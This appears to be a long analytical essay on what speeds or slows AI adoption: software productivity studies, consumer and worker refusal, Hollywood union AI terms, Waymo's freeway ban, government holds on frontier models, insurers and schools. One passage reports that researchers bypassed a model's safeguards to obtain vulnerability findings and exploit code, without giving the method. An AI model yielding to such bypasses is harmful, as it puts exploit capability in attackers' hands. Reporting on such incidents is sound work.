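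New firms may also avoid the problem. A company that starts out with AI, often called AI-native, can choose staff and procedures to suit the technology, so it has nothing to reorganise. The nearest evidence comes from inside the firm with the doubling target, where adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, and the same managers ran both, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how a whole new company would do.

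New companies also need time to grow. If AI-native firms had 1 percent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need more than five years to reach half of it. That would be much faster than the spread of electric factories, and it could be faster still if older firms reorganised because they were losing customers. But the many new apps that few people use suggest that cheap software does not easily win customers.

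Engineers have also used agents to rewrite large programs quickly. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000.

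The GitHub engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two. On that estimate, it went 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, AI must have accelerated at least 71 to 85 percent of the work, compared with 36 percent for ordinary releases.

Rewriting old software suits AI unusually well. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what to build, and engineers can compare the two programs' behaviour automatically. Customers don't have to change anything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that impressive demonstrations of this kind need independent evaluation. Even so, rewrites weaken one part of the case for slow change. The 12 percent figure suggests that old code holds AI back, and firms can now replace that code in months.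 The same people would still approve budgets and talk to customers, though.

### Better models or more practice

The two software studies reach different conclusions about why AI users' output keeps rising after adoption. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their output gain levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a much better model, in late November. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

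He and colleagues found that developers produced more the more they had already used AI, while users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. Their test of the releases is weak, because only 36 developers worked without AI after the last one. It also cannot detect an improvement that reached everyone at once, for example through AI reviewers. People may also use AI more because the model has improved, which would look like the effect of practice. The first study therefore has the better evidence on this point, although it measured commits, not finished software.

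If the gains come from better models, a firm that waits can buy most of them later. But if they come from practice, each firm has to spend months learning for itself, and early adopters will stay ahead unless they teach others.

To separate the effect of AI capability from that of reorganisation, researchers could give similar firms the same AI tools and help a random half redesign their work. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the redesigned firms should pull well ahead in sales or finished products. If advanced AI can work around old procedures, both groups should improve about equally with each new model. The trial would need to last several years, because reorganisation usually costs money before it earns any.

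Release counts would give earlier evidence of whether agents are taking over the slow steps. Autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while supervised agents raised commits by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. The newer tools brought more releases, but a smaller share of the coding gain carried through to releases. If agents are taking over the slow steps, that share should start to grow, and unreviewed code should not cause more failures in later years.

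AI is most advanced in software, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other work. If software releases continue to lag far behind coding, rapid change in most other industries would be unlikely. If releases catch up, that would be weaker evidence of rapid change in industries where mistakes are harder to undo.

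## What customers and workers can achieve by refusing

Some customers and workers try to slow AI deployment by turning down products that use AI or rejecting working terms that involve it. Far more people are uneasy about AI than eager for it. If most of the uneasy people acted on their concerns, they could affect the pace of deployment more than the heaviest users do.

### How many people would refuse

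*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter were content with the pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. A CBS News poll published the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

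Behaviour matches these opinions only loosely. One American employee in six uses AI at work every day, and nearly half of the parents who bid for an AI subscription wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it. People can use a chatbot and wish its makers would slow down without contradicting themselves, since no customer chooses the speed of development. But opinions about the pace are still a poor guide to how many people would give something up to avoid AI.

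Low use is also weak evidence of refusal. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent had used it or planned to use it to decide how to vote. The others include people who distrust AI and people who never look anything up before an election. Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides better evidence of refusal, because the people who left Google's AI Mode gave up a bonus payment.

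### When a small group can decide for everyone

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argued in a 2018 book that a stubborn minority as small as 4 percent can impose its choice on everyone else. He calls this the minority rule. His example is a caterer with a few Muslim customers who eat only halal food. The other customers can eat it too, so the caterer saves trouble by serving halal meat to everybody.

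Refusers have more influence when people gather in larger groups. Taleb imagines a daughter who won't eat genetically modified food. Her family stops buying it, and then the neighbours leave it out of the barbecue. If 4 percent of people refuse and families of four form at random, a refuser will be present in 15 percent of families, 48 percent of barbecues for four families, and 93 percent of parties for sixteen families. Real families share opinions, so refusers cluster and affect fewer groups than this. Similarly, one person who objects to an AI note-taker can often keep it out of a meeting of sixteen, because the others lose little by taking their own notes.

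A seller's decision depends on money as well as numbers. Let m be the margin a seller earns on each of N customers, and c the extra it would earn on each by using AI. A share r of customers will leave if the product uses AI, and the others don't care. Running two versions, one with AI and one without, costs an extra F. The seller's profit is then

- AI-free for everyone: N × m
- AI for everyone: N × (1 − r) × (m + c)
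- both versions: N × (m + (1 − r) × c) − F

Staying AI-free beats using AI for everyone when

r > c / (m + c)

and beats running both versions when F is larger than N × (1 − r) × c, the amount AI would save on the customers who accept it. If the margin is $10 and AI saves $1, refusers need to be about 9 percent of customers. If AI saves $5, they need to be 33 percent.

The table shows the profit from 1,000 customers when the margin is $10 and a second version costs $1,000.

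| AI saves per customer | Customers who refuse | AI-free for everyone | AI for everyone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 12% | **$10,000** | $9,680 | $9,880 |
| $5 | 12% | $10,000 | $13,200 | **$13,400** |
| $5 | 9% | $10,000 | **$13,650** | $13,550 |

When AI saves $1, the 12 percent who refuse it decide what everybody gets. When it saves $5, they get a separate version for themselves, or nothing if their share falls to 9 percent. Refusers therefore have the most influence early on, while AI saves little. As models become cheaper and more capable, the saving, c, rises, and the same group loses influence unless it grows.

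If everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast refused products that use it, a seller that added AI would lose 64 percent of its customers. A seller with a $10 margin per customer would then stay AI-free unless AI saved it almost $18 on each customer who remained. Companies often add AI to consumer products, so either the share who would actually leave must be much smaller, or many customers can't tell that a product uses AI or have nowhere else to go.

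### What the rule takes for granted

Taleb's rule works only if the majority is indifferent. Elli Fischer, a rabbi and writer, makes this point about kosher food in JTA's *The Barkan Winery Controversy*. A producer pays for strict certification if the new customers are worth more than the certification costs, and hardly anyone refuses food because its standards are too strict. So tiny communities can get thousands of products certified.

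A minority can fail to impose its demands when others object. The Israeli winery Barkan sought approval from the Badatz, a strict rabbinical certifier, which insisted that Ethiopian employees stop handling the wine because it doubted that they were Jewish. After a television report, thousands of Israelis called for a boycott. Within a day the owner had promised the employees their old jobs back, and the Badatz dropped its certification. The strict customers lost because meeting their demand would have driven away more people than it brought in.

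Eager AI users can also leave a seller, which makes it harder for refusers to keep AI out. In the example with a $10 margin and a $1 saving, suppose 5 percent of customers would leave a seller that did not offer AI. Refusers would then have to be 13.6 percent of customers, instead of 9.1 percent, before the seller did better without AI. In software for programmers, where many buyers choose a product for its AI, refusers would have no chance of keeping it out.

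The formula also leaves out competition. A rival might use AI and pass on part of the savings, which would attract customers who care about price but not about AI. The AI-free seller would be left with only the refusers and would have to charge them more. So the rule should work best where customers rarely compare prices or where AI saves little.

Strict minorities also do better when other people want the same thing for different reasons. According to Food Safety News (2013), American companies sold more than 135,000 kosher products, and over 12 million people bought them because they were kosher. Only 8 percent of these buyers were religious Jews, and half bought kosher food because they considered it healthful. Kosher food is therefore weaker evidence for the minority rule than it seems, because a much larger group was paying for it. People who refuse AI on principle might find similar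 allies among customers who take "no AI" as a sign of careful work.

Customers who want to avoid AI would need to know which products are AI-free. Kosher certifiers can inspect a factory and a laboratory can test grain, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished report whether AI helped write it. These customers may be buying AI-assisted work anyway, unless the supplier is honest or a contract lets someone check.

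### Genetically modified wheat

The American company Monsanto sold seed genetically modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers took up the soybean and maize versions quickly after 1996. Monsanto also developed a wheat version but shelved it in May 2004.

Monsanto needed farmers to buy its genetically modified wheat seed, and the farmers needed foreign customers, who bought about half of American wheat and a larger share of Canadian wheat. Important buyers in Japan and Europe did not want modified wheat. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then handled all exports from western Canada, had asked Monsanto to withdraw its application.

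A farmer who never planted the new wheat also stood to lose these buyers, because grain from many farms passes through the same trucks, silos and ships, and keeping two kinds apart is expensive and never quite reliable. F was high in the formula, so the industry had to choose one kind of wheat for everybody. If buyers of a quarter of the crop had refused the new wheat, the weedkiller savings would have had to exceed a third of the growers' margin to make up for the loss, and if buyers of half the crop had refused, the whole margin.

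Monsanto's own explanation was that the business looked less attractive than its other crops and that farmers were planting less spring wheat. Both explanations may be true, since a product that half the market might reject is an unattractive business. The buyers did not stop modified maize and soybeans, which mostly went into animal feed, oil and processed food, where fewer customers objected. Nor did they rule out modified wheat for good. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant variety in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it, which it did the next year.

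Most AI products are easier to separate than grain. A software company can usually switch a feature off for one client at little cost and leave it on for the rest. Microsoft's Classic plan, for example, offered its office subscription without Copilot. AI is more like grain when many people's work goes into one product. If a publisher refuses AI-made pictures and an illustration agency can't tell which of its artists use AI, the agency might have to forbid it for all of them or lose the publisher.

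### Why workers usually need to refuse together

A worker who refuses to use AI withholds labour, and what matters is whether the employer can manage without it. Suppose a share r of workers refuse and the employer replaces none of them. The others use AI and produce a fraction g more than before. Total output is then (1 − r) × (1 + g) of what it was, which falls short only if

r > g / (1 + g)

The rule for workers has the same form as the rule for customers. If AI makes its users 50 percent more productive, up to a third of the workforce can refuse it without reducing the employer's total output. If AI doubles its users' output, up to half can refuse. Employers may also recruit new workers who accept AI, which would weaken the refusers further.

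A union can bring r close to 100 percent, at least for a while. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) did this in 2023, when it struck against the major Hollywood studios. The studios needed scripts, the Guild represented most of the experienced people who could write them, and AI could not yet produce usable ones by itself. The strike lasted 148 days (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*) and ended with rules on AI and minimum numbers of writers on a show. Ninety-nine percent of voting members approved the contract (Michigan Public, 2023).

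The terms the writers won in 2023 restrict how studios use AI but do not ban it. Studios may not require a writer to use AI, or treat AI output as source material in a way that cuts a writer's pay or credit. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees, and their leaders did not treat every use of it as a threat.

Actors also struck in 2023, worried about digital replicas, or AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union, explains that the employer owns a replica made from an actor's work on a film but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment.

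An actor's right to refuse a digital replica protects them less if the producer can hire someone else who will agree to one. When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire them for withholding consent to a replica, SAG-AFTRA told them that the short answer was yes. A star whom the studio has built a film around can refuse a scan and keep the role, but an actor hired for a single day probably can't.

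### What the 2026 contracts added

The 2026 negotiations were much calmer. The writers reached an agreement within weeks (Fortune, 2026), and members ratified it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The agreement runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual.

According to the WGA's summary, the contract keeps all of the 2023 protections on AI. The main addition is that a company must now tell the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that will generate material. The Guild can then ask for a discussion, including about payment to writers, but the contract doesn't guarantee payment, and the right to a discussion doesn't let the Guild block a licence.

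The writers made health insurance a key focus of their negotiations because studios had been making fewer shows and medical costs were rising. The new contract should bring the health fund at least $321 million in extra contributions. A union that has to use its bargaining power to rescue its health fund has less left for AI.

Actors won more detailed terms, and 91.4 percent of those voting approved them, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes:

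- A replica that a studio builds from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, now has the same protection as a scanned one.
- Studios need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language, for productions that start filming from July 2027. Previously they did not.
- An actor who supplies a replica made elsewhere must receive at least a day performer's pay for its use, with residuals where a human performance would earn them.
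- Studios may not use a replica during a strike where its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The last rule protects actors' ability to refuse, because a strike would cost a studio much less if it could keep filming with copies of its striking cast. But the rule covers only replicas of real people, and only uses that need consent. Studios can still make some digital alterations without asking, provided the changes keep to the way the scene was originally scripted, performed or recorded.

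The contract has separate rules for wholly AI-generated performers, which it calls Synthetics. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI actress. The union was expected to demand that any production using one pay what a human would have earned into a compensation fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said this "Tilly Tax" was unacceptable, because the studios' use of AI performers was still hypothetical and they dislike making rules for technology with no track record.

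The studios agreed instead that they do not intend to give a human role to a Synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value". They also have to show that a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, would not do as well. A producer must notify the union and bargain before using a Synthetic. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the filming schedule.

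Terms like these reduce c in the customers' formula, because every delay, payment and legal risk offsets some of what AI would save. Their effect will depend on arbitrators, since the contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will discourage studios. A studio may also be tempted to test the phrase with a case it expects to win. An AI-generated character with a human voice falls outside the definition of a Synthetic, so a studio could hire a voice actor and avoid the procedure.

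TheWrap thought no union could negotiate an outright ban, and both unions now have contracts until 2030. In the three years between the last two contracts, AI-generated actors went from a distant worry to a central subject of bargaining. By the time the unions can credibly threaten another strike over AI, studios may need far fewer writers and actors than they do now.

### The backlash against Duolingo

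In 2025, customers of the language-learning app Duolingo protested against the company's use of AI without a union or a formal boycott. In April its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in a published memo that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Two days later Duolingo released 148 new courses built with AI, more than doubling its catalogue. Users announced on social media that they were deleting the app, some giving up records of daily practice that went back years. In May von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what Duolingo's employees did, and that the company was hiring as fast as before.

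Duolingo's users had more bargaining power than the company because there are many other ways to practise Spanish. But fewer than one in ten monthly users had a subscription, so the company lost little money directly when a free user left. Year-over-year growth in daily users slowed from 49 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 40 percent in the second, which von Ahn blamed partly on the reaction to the memo.

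The memo can explain only part of that slowdown, because growth had been slowing for several quarters. If growth had stayed at 49 percent, Duolingo would have had about 51 million daily users instead of 48 million, so it lost at most about 6 percent of them to the backlash. Even if AI saved only a tenth of the margin on each customer, 9 percent of customers would have to leave to cancel the savings.

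The users won a change of tone and an assurance about employees, but the AI-made courses stayed, and von Ahn's clarification left the plan for contractors in place. Embarrassment probably worked faster than lost revenue here, but its effect can also fade sooner. Chief executives may also have learned to announce less about their use of AI, which would make it harder for customers to notice or refuse.

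### Painters who gave in

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed workers whose refusal failed. The researchers recruited 17 Chinese digital painters in 2021, before image generators were widely available, and surveyed and interviewed them every year until 2025. Eleven were professionals who worked on games, illustrations and similar commissions, and six were hobbyists.

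The painters mostly resisted AI at first, then used it for practical reasons, and later reconsidered what it meant for their work. Pressure from other painters often led to what Meng and colleagues call "reluctant adoption". The painters' worries about copyright, authorship and insecure work grew as they adopted the tools.

A client who wants a character design seldom needs a particular painter, and with an image generator may not need one at all. No organisation stopped other painters from taking a job that one had refused, so each refuser lost work while the client lost almost nothing. Earlier research cited by Meng and colleagues found that clients used AI's speed as a reason to push fees down, especially for freelancers and newcomers, which would also have hurt painters who kept AI out of their own work. These painters were close to a collective trap, in which each had reason to use AI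 though all might have been better off if everyone had refused.

The study is small, and interviews can't show how many of the painters would have adopted AI anyway to save time. Only 13 of the 17 were still taking part at the end. Painters who quit the trade rather than use AI would have had little reason to keep answering yearly questions about it, so the study may have lost some of its most determined refusers.

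## How regulators, insurers, courts and schools slow AI or attach conditions

The painters who refused to use AI lost work because clients could hire somebody else, but a regulator is harder to replace. A regulator can be a veto point, meaning a person or body whose consent a deployment needs, so even the most eager adopter has to wait until it agrees.

Suppose a hospital wants AI to read scans. The hospital needs two months to prepare, its insurer takes three months to agree to cover the system, and the regulator takes nine months to approve it. If all three start on the same day, the system goes live after nine months. A more eager hospital that prepares in one month also waits nine months. If each step can start only when the last one ends, the first hospital goes live after 14 months and the more eager one after 13. Each extra approval also adds a chance of refusal. If a project needs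 five independent bodies to agree, and each agrees 90 percent of the time, it goes ahead 59 percent of the time.

A lasting condition can lower the final level of adoption, while a temporary ban may only delay it. In the invented industry where 10 percent of firms adopt AI whatever the others do, adoption settles at 20 percent. A one-year ban would delay that by a year without changing the 20 percent. A permanent condition that deters half of the eager firms would cut it to 10 percent, since 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.10.

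A rule that binds everyone at once can also remove the fear of falling behind. The parent who bought AI because all the classmates had it would have been $50 better off if nobody had started, which a school might be able to arrange but one family can't. In that example, though, the parent stops wanting to buy only when fewer than half of the classmates use AI, so a ban that most families ignored would leave the pressure in place.

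### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, needs approval from two agencies in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where its cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may charge for rides. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a larger operating area, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the CPUC, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The approval took effect on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's (CPUC 2026). Waymo was responsible for some of that delay, because the plan dates from January.

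A paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies that may test self-driving cars with a driver on board and six that may test without one. It names Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company with a permit to deploy them. Many of the others are probably not ready for a deployment permit.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had such a permit until California suspended it in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

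Waymo began freeway service in November 2025 (James 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*), but its cars had trouble with closed lanes. After 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways and filed a software recall (Curry 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It was the fleet's sixth recall (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

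On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The agency had already imposed one restriction after similar incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and Waymo's fixes had not ended the problem.

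The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Those areas were the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company called the wider pause voluntary. It was a sensible precaution, because officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas would have had little patience if a Waymo car had made the same mistake there soon afterward.

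Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, and the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Only riders in the five areas lost their fastest routes. To end the freeway restriction, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency set no date for a decision.

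### What the crash figures can and cannot settle

Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than human drivers on average. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

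Waymo's own figures are more favourable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) repeats the company's claim of 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles. If that is an 82 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes (3.8 per million miles) and Waymo had about 185 (0.7 per million miles).

These averages don't contradict the DMV. Waymo opened freeway rides only a year ago and stopped them for part of that time, so most of the miles behind the figures were probably on city streets. Crash counts also leave out cars that enter a closed lane but miss the workers. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101, but three incursions without an injury are weak evidence that incursions are safe. Even if each had a 63 percent chance of injuring someone, all three would end without injury about 5 percent of the time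 (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05), so the usual 95 percent standard can't rule out a risk that high.

The restriction also makes travel less safe for people who drive themselves instead of taking a Waymo. The company's figures imply about three extra injury crashes for every million miles they drive. The increase is probably smaller on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and some riders will take a slower Waymo instead of driving. The DMV gave more weight to a known fault that Waymo had already failed to fix once. A regulator that looked only at average crash rates would probably have kept the freeways open to Waymo.

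### Government limits on new models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

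The government used its power to control exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it first to a small group of approved partners.

| Model | Interruption | Length | What remained afterwards |
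|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | A stricter filter, and promises to cooperate with the government |
| Mythos 5 | Off from 12 June, with approval for some US organisations on 26 June | Two weeks for those organisations, longer for others | Anthropic consults the government before widening access |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview from 26 June, public release on 9 July | 13 days | Changes that OpenAI made after talks with officials |

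The Fable order followed a report on how Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. It warned that the standard behind this order would halt nearly all new models if applied to every developer.

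The 19 days probably did little harm to most users, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. The condition that followed, a new filter from Anthropic, may matter more to heavy users. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who uses agents all day will run into it far more often than someone who asks for a recipe. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the filter slows such work without stopping it.

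In a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a framework for companies to give the government early access to powerful models, for up to 30 days before wider release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no duty to get a licence. Just Security explains that a compulsory permit would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither.

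Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The order to Anthropic supports that view, because OpenAI agreed to its delay after seeing Anthropic lose its best product overnight. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the delay as voluntary and said such government access should not become the long-term default. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

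If a company releases a model every three months and each one must wait 30 days for review, users get every model a month late. The delay grows only if the review also holds up work on the next model, for example because the company needs the revenue or learns from how customers use the product.

### Insurers

An insurer can't forbid a firm to use AI, but it can refuse to cover losses that AI causes. Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when a customer sues them over an injury or damage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for claims arising from generative AI. One version applies to the whole policy, and a narrower one applies only to harms such as defamation and some copyright claims over advertising. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost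 any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Each insurer decides whether to attach such clauses, so their existence doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

Suppose AI would save a design firm $50,000 a year but carries a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $10 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so AI is worth using on average. If an insurer charges $30,000 a year to cover the risk, the firm still gains $20,000. If the firm has $2 million in assets, an uninsured claim would bankrupt it.

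Bankruptcy does not always deter the owners. If they can lose only the firm's $2 million, their expected loss is $4,000 a year, and they may use AI uninsured and leave the victim to bear most of the loss. An exclusion effectively blocks the use of AI when someone else, such as a client or lender, requires the firm to have cover.

Some insurers sell cover that pays out when an AI system performs worse than promised. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has done so since 2018. These insurers have to test the system first, and may charge more or refuse cover if the results are poor.

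In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms over 300 days to estimate how much AI insurance speeds up adoption. A language model made each firm's decisions about buying AI and insurance. Across three runs with AI insurance on sale and three without it, an average of 84 percent of firms ended up using AI when they could insure it, compared with 75 percent when they couldn't, and average bankruptcies fell from 4.3 to 1.3. Since most firms adopted AI even without insurance, insurers in the simulation influenced the pace of adoption but didn't control it.

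That is weak evidence about real firms. Yuan and colleagues designed the simulated firms to be especially sensitive to losses, so insurance predictably reassured them. The model that made the decisions was also small, and it may not respond to risk as a finance director would.

### Therapists, lawyers and schools

Professional rules more often attach conditions than stop AI outright, but an Illinois law on psychotherapy does both. Since August 2025, companies may not offer therapy by AI in the state, and a licensed therapist may not let AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in the therapist's place. Therapists may still use it for scheduling and notes, but clients must consent in writing if the software records or transcribes their sessions. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The ban has no end date, but it covers only services that offer therapy, so it does not stop people from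 describing their depression to an ordinary chatbot.

Judges have mostly relied on lawyers' existing duty to check what they file. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A few weeks earlier Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, had begun requiring lawyers to certify that a person would check anything AI drafted. The appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule and dropped it in 2024.

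A duty to check AI output keeps one step of the work at human speed, as code review does in software. If a brief takes two hours to check, finishing it takes at least two hours, however good the model becomes.

Schools have reversed their positions on AI faster than courts. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the block in May. The chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the first reaction had overlooked what the technology could do. The block did not cover students' own phones, so it did little to keep AI out of homework and gave families no assurance that other children were working without it.

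New York's schools could block a single website in 2023, but when Los Angeles's schools disabled Google's AI answers in November 2026, they had to remove a feature from a search engine that their students use for everything else. A district with fewer technical staff might have had to choose between search with AI and no search at all. A supplier can therefore make AI harder for schools to refuse by building it into something they already need.

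### Ways around a veto

Users can sometimes get around restrictions on AI tools. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding age checks, clearer notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools that get around such blocks.

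Some of the programmers probably used those tools, and others went back to working as they had a few months earlier. The initial fall looks too large for ChatGPT alone to explain, since it was then only four months old. But bans do stop less determined people. Danish workers who did not use chatbots named their employers' restrictions as one of the main reasons, so unofficial use replaces only part of what a ban prevents. The eager minority are the most likely to evade a ban, so one that is easy to evade may widen the gap between them and everyone else.

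Firms can also move to a place with looser rules. Tesla started a paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, when Texas did not require the kind of permits that California does. By contrast, Waymo responded to one state's decision by pausing its service nationwide, including in three other states, probably because it already had a business in California to lose.

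No government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the federal framework does not restrict such models, including Chinese ones, once they are released. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, the June order kept a capable product from law-abiding customers without taking that ability away from attackers. The case for holding a model back is stronger when it can do something that no downloadable model can.

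Higher levels of government may also take power from lower ones. In March 2026 the White House published a plan asking Congress for a national approach to AI (Reason, 2026). According to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states would keep their authority over child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own purchases of AI. They would mainly lose the power to regulate how companies develop frontier models. A school district could still refuse a product. It is less clear whether a law like the one in Illinois would survive, because professional licensing is not among the listed exceptions. The plan changes no state law unless Congress acts on it.

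The European Union's AI Act shows how restrictions can weaken before they take effect. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, and were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Uncertainty about the requirements may lead careful buyers to wait, and sellers who expect further delays have little reason to prepare.

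### What a country pays for slowing alone

Opponents of national limits on AI often cite foreign competition. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned in June that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell their own models abroad.

A country that slows AI deployment gives up the benefits for as long as the delay lasts, and it may lose business to countries that didn't wait. If driverless taxis would save a country $500 million a year, a one-year delay costs $500 million even though foreign taxis can't compete for its passengers. A translation agency that has to do without AI loses the savings and may also lose clients, who can quickly send their work abroad.

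In the twelve-country experiment, firms planned to invest more in AI when they learned that domestic rivals were ahead, but did not clearly respond to information about firms in Germany, France and Italy. If firms mainly respond to domestic rivals, a national rule that slows them all should reduce the pressure on each to adopt AI, and adoption abroad should restore little of that pressure.

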